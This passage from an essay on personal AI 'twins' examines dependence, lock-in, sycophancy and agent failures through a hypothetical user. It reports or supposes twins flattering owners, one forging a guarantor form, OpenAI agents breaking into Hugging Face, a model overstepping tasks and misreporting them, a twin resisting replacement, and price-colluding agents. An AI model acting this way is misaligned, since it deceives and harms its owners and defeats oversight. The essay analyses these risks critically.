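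Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which gave the team access that outsiders don't have but also gave those two an interest in the result. The team could see only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. If a twin weakened its owner's judgement, it would do so slowly, over hundreds of conversations, and any one of them might look harmless.

### Letting the twin do the talking

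In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner 50 to 100 times or more. Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and instructions, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one. Some users later regretted sending AI-written messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

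Someone who asks a chatbot to write a message at least has to read it to copy it. A twin could conduct the whole exchange with Lena's brother and report that all is well. She would then miss details she needs for their next conversation, such as which subject he avoids. He might also confide in the twin, thinking it was Lena. If Lena finds it difficult to talk to him, each exchange she avoids is likely to make the next one harder and increase her temptation to hand it to the twin.

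People can also come to rely on an AI for company. Lange cites research suggesting that isolated people can form an attachment to a chatbot that damages their other relationships. In a four-week trial published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had about 1,000 people use ChatGPT. Those who used it most tended to report more loneliness and to socialise less. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

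This evidence doesn't apply directly to twins. A twin that arranges dinner with friends might make its owner less lonely, while one that answers her friends for her might make her lonelier. Counting the messages sent in her name couldn't distinguish the two, so researchers would have to measure how much time she and her friends spent together.

### How delegation feeds on itself

Suppose Lena gets a good deal on 90% of leases and her twin on 85%, so she should negotiate for herself. But she is busy, so the twin handles the next few, and without practice her own rate falls to 80%. Now she is right to delegate, although the twin hasn't improved.

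An owner's approvals also get worse as she loses practice. Someone who hasn't looked at a lease for six years may miss an unusual notice period in the twin's draft and approve it. Nothing goes wrong at first, so she becomes more willing to let the twin handle the next lease alone. Unlike approval fatigue, which can make her careless within an afternoon, this decline takes years, and rest doesn't reverse it.

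The experiments show that unaided performance can drop, and that people who had relied on the AI for answers to fraction problems gave up more often without it. They don't show that people who have lost a skill go on to delegate more, which the loop requires. The loop would also be weak if skills returned quickly, as the misinformation study suggests they might.

Gwern hopes that owners will instead grow by answering the few hard questions the twin still asks each day. He has had a model interview him with questions whose answers it can't predict, and he says he often needs a break after answering one. Spending ten minutes on such a question may well develop a person's judgement more than an hour of routine email.

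But the questions that teach the twin something may not be the ones Lena needs to practise on. If the twin can predict that she would ask for a lower rent, it may never consult her, and she would lose the practice that keeps her able to do so. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in factories and cockpits. Automation took over the routine work, which had been the operators' practice for the rare, difficult cases still left to them.

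Gwern finishes less than one good essay a month and would like a twin to write as many as three a day, which would leave him about 160 minutes to read, criticise and check each one. He could probably judge them well because he has spent many years writing, but a 20-year-old who started with such a twin would have to judge essays without having learned to write them.

### What it costs to leave

Lena could lose her twin if the provider closes, replaces the model with one that understands her less well, or raises the price beyond what she can afford. She would lose its record of agreements made in her name, her standing instructions, its connections to dozens of services, and whatever it had learned from her corrections. Lange describes these as an investment that accumulates.

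That investment lets the provider charge more. Suppose teaching a new twin would take Lena 60 hours, and she values her time at 20 euros an hour. Switching would then take 1,200 euros' worth of her time. If she expects to use a twin for three more years, her provider could charge about 33 euros a month more than an equally good rival before switching became worthwhile.

People can also miss the model itself. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Lange thinks companies should match what a system says to what they can sustain, so a twin shouldn't tell Lena it will always be there if its provider may retire it next year. He would also give established users a say in major changes where feasible.

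Under EU data protection law, Lena can obtain the personal data she has provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company. This should cover her messages and instructions. It helps much less with what the twin has concluded about her, because regulators' guidance excludes data that the company inferred.

A text record is fairly easy to move, because any capable model can read it and Lena can check whether anything is missing. A twin trained into a model's weights is much harder to move, because the training adjusts numbers inside one particular model, and those adjustments are useless in a model with a different structure. If the provider keeps its model secret, it would have to hand over the model, its most valuable property, for Lena to take her twin elsewhere.

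Gwern's append-only log avoids part of this problem, since a new provider could train a new twin from the original material. But Lena would have to pay for the training again, and the new twin might draw different conclusions from the same emails, so she would need to test it before trusting it with a lease. It would also lack anything the old twin had learned from corrections missing from the log.

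Lena's right to take her data to another provider does little for her if she can't live without a twin. If letting agencies began to answer only AI agents, she could change providers but couldn't stop using a twin. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want people to be able to refuse a twin without losing access to work, education, care or public services.

### The case for depending on it

People have always depended on others for things they could have learned to do. Many competent adults have never filed their own tax return, and few feel diminished by it. Lena may prefer to spend her limited time becoming a better cellist rather than a better negotiator. An adviser who insisted that she practise negotiating would be imposing his own idea of a good life.

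A twin covers more of a person's life than an accountant does. If Lena's accountant retires, she still has her doctor, her friends and her own knowledge of her lease, and another accountant can read her files. One twin might replace several of these people, so if it failed, she would lose all of that help at once. This is a reason to keep good records and a second source of help, but not to refuse to delegate.

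Someone whose memory is failing, or who can't speak on the phone, may already depend on a relative to make every appointment. A twin would let her make them herself and keep the reason private. She would then depend on the twin, but perhaps with more control over her life. Bonagiri and colleagues note that tools of this kind may become practically necessary for taking part in work, education or healthcare, and argue that people shouldn't have to be wealthy to have them. Owners who can't manage these tasks alone also have the most to lose if a provider withdraws the product. An overworked parent falls between them and owners who could easily manage without a twin, since she could do the tasks herself but would have to give up sleep.

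### Designs that keep the owner in practice

A twin could help while leaving its owner part of the work. Bastani's study included a tutor version of the AI that guided students through the work, which partly prevented the harm, according to Liu and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had no AI. Lena's twin could ask her what she would offer the landlord before showing its own suggestion.

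Schrage proposes a stricter design, which he calls Reflective Escrow. The agent finishes the work but holds it back until the owner changes an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or her idea of success in the request. Rewording alone doesn't count. He would use this only for decisions with serious consequences and let most actions go through. He would also measure how often she accepts the agent's first answer, so an executive who changes one of 17 recommendations would have a deference rate of about 94%.

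Schrage acknowledges that the number can't show whether Lena is negligent or has an excellent agent. The escrow has a similar weakness. If the twin's draft is already right, Lena has to invent a change before the escrow releases it, and she may learn to do so without thinking. Schrage doesn't report testing the design. A gentler version would let her release the draft unchanged if she could explain why it was right.

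Schrage also predicts that people who use agents to avoid deliberation will report rising satisfaction and productivity, and that both gains will be real. So neither the owner nor the provider would have an obvious reason to change anything. He concedes that many people won't want an agent that makes them reflect, and that agents that simply do things may be a mercy and may win the market.

The most practical approach may be to protect only a few skills. Lena could decide to always answer her brother herself, to negotiate every second lease herself with the twin as an adviser, and to leave train fares entirely to the twin. She would have to decide this early, while she can still judge what she would be giving up.

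### When everyone delegates

Delegation that suits each owner can still weaken owners as a group. Suppose 100 tenants rent from the same company, and they could win a rent cut of 20 euros a month for everyone if 30 of them came to a meeting. Lena, one of the tenants, knows that her attendance would hardly affect the result, and her twin can get her 5 euros a month off in a few minutes. She stays home, the others reason the same way, and each ends up 15 euros a month worse off than they could have been.

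Jan Kulveit and others made a much broader argument of this kind in 2025. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI will gradually outcompete people for their roles in the economy and culture. As people become less central to these systems, they lose the ability to keep the systems in line with human values. Employers, for example, listen to their workers partly because they need them. Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. The AI-assisted output could spread if it is more efficient, even if it reflects human values less well.

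Twins might also make it easier for people to organise. Lena's twin could find the other 99 tenants and work out a common position in an afternoon, with almost no effort from any of them. Gwern expects twins to let people take part in far more political decisions than they have time for, consulting their owners only when unsure. He also thinks twins could let officials exercise some real supervision over systems that move too fast for humans to follow.

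Consulting people's twins would help only if the twins expressed what their owners think. On the HABERMOLT website, opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing their users. If a city council consulted 10,000 twins running on the same model, the answers might reflect the model more than the residents.

A sceptic can also point out that people have lost central economic roles before. Machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries, but the workers' descendants kept their political influence. Kulveit's side can answer that those workers moved into jobs where employers still needed people, and that AI may take those jobs too. But pensioners have a great deal of influence in many democracies because they vote, even though employers don't need them. People could keep that kind of influence even if AI did most of the work, unless they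 also let their twins decide how they vote.

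## When the model beneath the twin goes wrong

Lena's twin could fail her even if its provider takes no commissions and nobody attacks the twin. The language model it runs on may have learned to please people, or to finish a task even without permission. Training the model on her writing may not remove these habits, and could add new ones.

### How a model learns to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful. Suppose Lena complains that her brother only writes when he wants money, although her own record includes messages from him on her last three birthdays. A sycophantic twin would agree with her and draft a cold reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted,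 and a twin that contradicted Lena when she was right would be no improvement.

Training on approval can produce this habit. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score well on its predictions. The last step can magnify a small bias. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good honest one 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the flattering answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training runs its full course, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

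e^(0.2/β)

where β sets how closely the model must keep to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often ends up flattering people 88% of the time.

It is less clear how biased people's choices are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of these choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest when the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, the gap was 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about morality or other people, which should worry anyone designing a twin. Lena's complaint about her brother is this kind of claim. In the other two collections, the gap for such claims was 3.4 points and −2.3 points.

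In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A twin that learns from whether Lena approves its drafts would be learning from a very similar signal.

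Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 attractive values. The rule for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on each rule and on its opposite. The copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers chose the values because they seemed likely to cause it. In a related study published in *Nature* in 2026, Lujain Ibrahim and others found that training several models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

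### Why a personal model may flatter more

A model can become more sycophantic when it knows more about its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from each student's history, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable. When the models received a memory profile of the student, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% with GPT-4.1 Mini, but didn't change significantly with GPT-5.1.

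Some of this may have little to do with the person. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after an invented conversation that came from none of the students. But knowledge of the user seemed to matter in another part of the study, where two models explained political topics and the students rated how far each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could work out what those views were. If this holds for twins, the better a twin understands Lena, the more it may slant what it tells her.

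Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a profile affected 14 models from 2024 to 2026, using 3,298 messages written for invented users. The table shows how adding a profile to the message changed the rate of inappropriate agreement.

| What the model read before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A profile of this user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.53 |
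| The profile, then a long series of maths and science questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation that revealed someone's personality, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The maths and science questions alone | −1.45 |

The profile made all 14 models worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Its effect was the same whether the stakes were medium or high, so the models were apparently no more careful when a mistake would matter more. The tone of the message made a larger difference. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Lena might therefore get better advice by saying that she wants to hear objections. All the researchers worked at Meta, which sells a personal agent, although their results are unfavorable to such products.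 The users were invented, so the rates don't show how often real owners would encounter the problem.

A twin can also flatter Lena by agreeing with her mistaken memories. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memories, includes questions that refer to plausible events missing from the model's memory, to see whether the model goes along with them. Suppose Lena insists that she told the twin in May never to go above 1,450 euros, when she said 1,500. If the twin agrees, she loses one of the main benefits of its record, which is that it can correct her memory.

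Gwern's design might avoid some of this, because he would train the model to predict what its owner would say, whether or not that pleases her. But even a perfect prediction of Lena's opinion can't give her a second opinion. If she wrongly believes that 1,520 euros is a fair rent, an accurate twin will say so too. Hearing her mistake repeated in her own style might convince her more than a chatbot's flattery would. Gwern also plans to train the twin on the answers its owner accepts, which would bring back some of the pressure to please.

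A partial remedy is to withhold the profile when the question doesn't need it, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest for tasks that call for correction. The twin could ask a fresh model what similar flats cost, without mentioning Lena, her landlord or what she hopes to hear. This works for rents, but it is harder to ask anonymously whether she is being unfair to her brother, since the answer depends on their history.

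### Finishing the job without permission

Suppose Lena tells her twin to get the lease signed by Friday. On Thursday the landlord asks for a guarantor. Her father would probably agree, but he is walking in the mountains and can't be reached. The twin has a scan of his passport from an old holiday booking and uses it to fill in the guarantor form in his name. Lena never forbade this, and the lease is signed on time.

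OpenAI built a test for this kind of overreach after some of its agents left a cybersecurity exercise in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its deployment safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra may still overstep occasionally, since a limited number of tests can miss rare cases.

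In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and that in some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, apparently didn't name.

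The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI hadn't yet established what caused the decline, but a simple example shows how training could cause one. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task, even by overstepping, and 0.3 for stopping to ask, but loses 1 point if the grader notices it overstepped. If the grader notices with probability *d*, finishing by overstepping earns 1 − 2*d* points on average. Stopping to ask earns more only if *d* is above 35%. An incomplete report makes overstepping harder to notice, so the same training could also reward inaccurate reports.

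These results apply only partly to a personal agent. OpenAI tested the models on demanding technical work, and a consumer product adds restrictions, such as asking the user before it sends anything. But a tester can list which computers an agent may touch, whereas Lena has never listed what her twin may do with her father's passport. Ordinary software can stop the twin from opening her savings account, but it can't easily distinguish an honest form from a forged one. Her approval helps only if the twin accurately describes what she is approving. If it tells her that "the guarantor form is complete" when the form is forged, she may well press yes.

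It is reassuring that OpenAI found the fault and gave up a launch because of it. But the episode shows that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next, and most owners will receive new versions automatically.

### When "me" means the copy

A twin with Lena's conscience wouldn't forge her father's signature, which is roughly why Gwern expects a twin to be trustworthy. But he also says a chatbot may understand what its user wants without caring about it, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for results). This is a problem for his own plan too, because a twin built on an existing model inherits that model's earlier training.

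Even a perfect copy of Lena's values might not serve her interests. Many of her preferences are about herself, such as keeping her flat, getting credit for her work and not losing her job to someone else. "My work" means the work of whoever has the preference, so a twin that copies the preference exactly may want credit for its own work. It may also object when Lena considers replacing it with a rival product, and if she hates taking orders, it might hate taking them from her.

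Assistance games avoid this by having the machine learn what Lena wants while its own aim remains to help her. A developer could do something similar with a twin by training it on third-person statements about Lena. But the twin couldn't copy from Lena a wish to serve her as her agent, so the developer would have to instil that wish and test for it, as with any assistant. The twin's loyalty would then depend on the developer's training, and the twin would no longer be trustworthy by definition.

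Gwern could reply that a language model's copied preferences are only tendencies to produce certain text, and that a twin told whom it works for will interpret pronouns correctly. That may be right. So far, both the objection and the claim it disputes rest on argument. A researcher could test them by asking a twin for advice on a question where its interests and its owner's would differ, such as whether she should delete it, and comparing its advice with an assistant's.

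### Like the owner, but better

Gwern wants a twin whose work its owner would recognise as what she would have said, only better. But wherever the twin improves on Lena, we can't tell from her past behaviour whether the change is good. Finding another way to distinguish improvements from mistakes is most of what makes AI alignment hard. Anyone who could make a copy of a person more capable without corrupting its values would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

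Sometimes a twin does better than its owner only because it is more patient. Lena would compare ten flats before she got bored, and her twin could compare 300 by the same standards. Gwern partly means this when he suggests that a twin could improve on its owner's essays simply by doing more work on them. This is the easiest kind of improvement to trust, but extra work can also turn up options that the owner never had to judge. While looking for ways to lower the rent, the twin might discover that the landlord is getting divorced and needs a tenant quickly. The twin can't tell from Lena's emails whether she would use this against him, because she has never known such a thing about anyone she was bargaining with.

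### Whether questions and slow drift are enough

Gwern acknowledges that his proposal doesn't solve AI alignment in general, but he thinks it doesn't have to. A twin doesn't need to know what is good for everyone, because it can ask its owner what she wants, and ask again if it is still unsure. Its values can drift, as long as they drift too slowly to matter much within one human lifetime. He expects this to allow more than 99% autonomy, though not 100%.

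The reply has some force. People can work with accountants whose values differ from theirs because the accountant's powers are limited and most mistakes can be fixed. A twin that handles errands and asks about anything important could be useful in the same way, even if nobody solves the general problem.

But small changes add up over a lifetime of updates. Suppose the twin loses 0.1% of its remaining agreement with Lena each month, which she would never notice. After 50 years, only 55% would be left (0.999⁶⁰⁰). To keep 95%, the monthly loss would have to stay below about 0.009%. Her corrections should slow the drift, but only where she notices it. Gwern also plans to move the twin to a better underlying model from time to time. Each move could cause a sudden change in behaviour, which a rule about slow drift wouldn't cover.

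Lena will also change, partly because of the twin. If it gradually becomes less patient with her brother, and she reads its summaries of his messages for years, she may become less patient with him too. She would then say she approves of its replies. Asking her shows only whether she and the twin agree, and they can keep agreeing while both of them change. She could sometimes compare the twin's answers with decisions she made years earlier, but this couldn't show whether she had changed for the better.

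The reply also depends on the twin asking when it should and reporting truthfully what it has done. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on both counts than the model before it. Frequent questions can catch many errors in a twin's picture of its owner, but they are a poor defence against a twin that fails to ask when it should.

### What personal training can do to a model's character

Gwern's twin would keep training on its owner's words, and narrow training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise badly misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

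Most owners' emails contain no sabotage, so this experiment exaggerates the danger to an ordinary twin. But in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others found that fine-tuning a model even on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. Gwern mentions the risk of emergent misalignment in half a sentence, citing work on models that developers had trained only to be helpful. The risk deserves more attention in a proposal that depends on constant fine-tuning.

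Suppose Lena often tells people that she is stuck in traffic when she hasn't left home. A twin trained on her messages might learn that she tells this white lie. It might also learn to lie whenever the truth is awkward, and then lie to her. Nobody knows how often training on personal messages would make a twin dishonest in this way. Betley's team found that the stated reason for the behaviour mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write it but didn't become malicious elsewhere. Gwern's plan to add a commentary explaining what the owner's messages mean might also help for this reason, though he doesn't mention it. A note that Lena lies to spare people's feelings, and regrets it when the matter is serious, could make the twin less likely to learn to lie in general.

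A damaged twin might be hard to recognise. Gwern wants the twin to be profane, heretical or rude if its owner is, and he counts any attempt to remove these traits as a failure of imitation. If the twin is rude to the landlord, Lena can't easily tell whether it is copying her temper or is damaged. She could give the twin and the model it started from a few hundred questions about honesty and harm, unrelated to her life, and compare their answers.

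Constant training makes such tests less useful, because the twin changes after every message and is no longer the version that passed. The software could instead save the day's lessons, train overnight, run the tests and return to the previous version if the twin failed them, but then Lena's corrections wouldn't take effect until morning. As another check on his prototype, Gwern suggests letting the twin talk to a copy of itself, because chatbots that do this often end up in strange, repetitive conversations. He would see where the twin went wrong and write his own replies for it to learn from.

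### Two thousand errors a day

The failures so far have involved only Lena's twin. But OpenAI (2026) runs every Dot on GPT-6 Astra, and other providers are likely to run millions of twins on one model too. Suppose 10 million twins each do 20 tasks a day and make one serious error per 100,000 tasks. That is an average of 2,000 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the daily total will nearly always be between 1,900 and 2,100. The errors will involve different landlords, dentists and banks, and the provider can employ enough people to deal with them.

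If the errors have a common cause, they can arrive together. For *N* tasks that each fail with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the daily total, which measures how much it typically varies, is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

where *ρ* is the average correlation between one task's failure and another's. With no correlation, the answer is about 45. If *ρ* is only one in a million, it is about 634. That tiny correlation means that when one task fails, the chance that another one fails rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000. In the extreme case, a whole year's errors would fall on a single day, and 730,000 people would be affected at once.

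A shared trigger could be ordinary. A large letting company might change its standard renewal email so that silence now counts as acceptance, and every twin on the same model might file the email as a routine notice. Tens of thousands of tenants would be bound to a higher rent before any complained. Personal training would probably do little to prevent this, because it would teach each twin how to treat its owner's brother, for example, but the twins would still read a standard email in much the same way.

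Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the provider can fix a fault in every twin as soon as somebody finds it. The provider can also try an update on a few owners first. If 1% of the 10 million twins received a new version, they would do 2 million tasks a day and normally make about 20 serious errors. A version that tripled the rate would make about 60, which would be obvious within a day if the provider heard about every error. If owners reported only one in ten, the provider would receive about six reports a day instead of two and would need several days to be sure. A trial would also miss a fault triggered by something that didn't come up during the trial, such as a form that people fill in once a year.

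Lena could have another company's model check the lease, but different models make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If the twin misread one lease in 100, an equally accurate checker whose errors were independent would leave one misreading uncaught in every 10,000 leases. A checker that shared 30% of the twin's misreadings would leave 30 uncaught. The second opinion would still be worth having, but it would catch 70% of the twin's errors instead of 99%.

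### Agents that act together

Agents can also influence one another. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together without authorisation in the Hugging Face attack. The incident shows that many agents can join in a harmful plan, but it is little evidence of how readily twins would. Those agents were all working on the same exercise in one developer's tests, whereas twins would have different owners and errands.

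Experiments on pricing are closer to a twin's work. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language-model agents that set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents quickly set prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. If several landlords in Lena's town used such agents, she could face higher rents even though the landlords had made no agreement.

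Those agents served their own firms well and harmed the customers. Two agents would have to share some other aim to work against both of the people they represent, and there is much less evidence that this happens. It could happen without a conspiracy, though. Suppose Lena's twin and the landlord's agent have both learned that people approve of quick deals. They settle on a rent of 1,500 euros within a minute, and both Lena and the landlord are pleased with the speed. Neither agent mentions that the landlord pays a gardener 100 euros a month, or that Lena would do the gardening for 60 euros off the rent. Lena and the landlord therefore miss a combined gain of 100 euros a month, of which 60 would have gone to Lena for her work and 40 to the landlord.

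A provider that ran both agents could search for such deals, but it would have to read both sides' private limits. Researchers could study the problem without using anyone's records by inventing negotiations in which a better deal exists for both sides. They could then check whether two agents on the same model miss that deal more often than two agents on different models.
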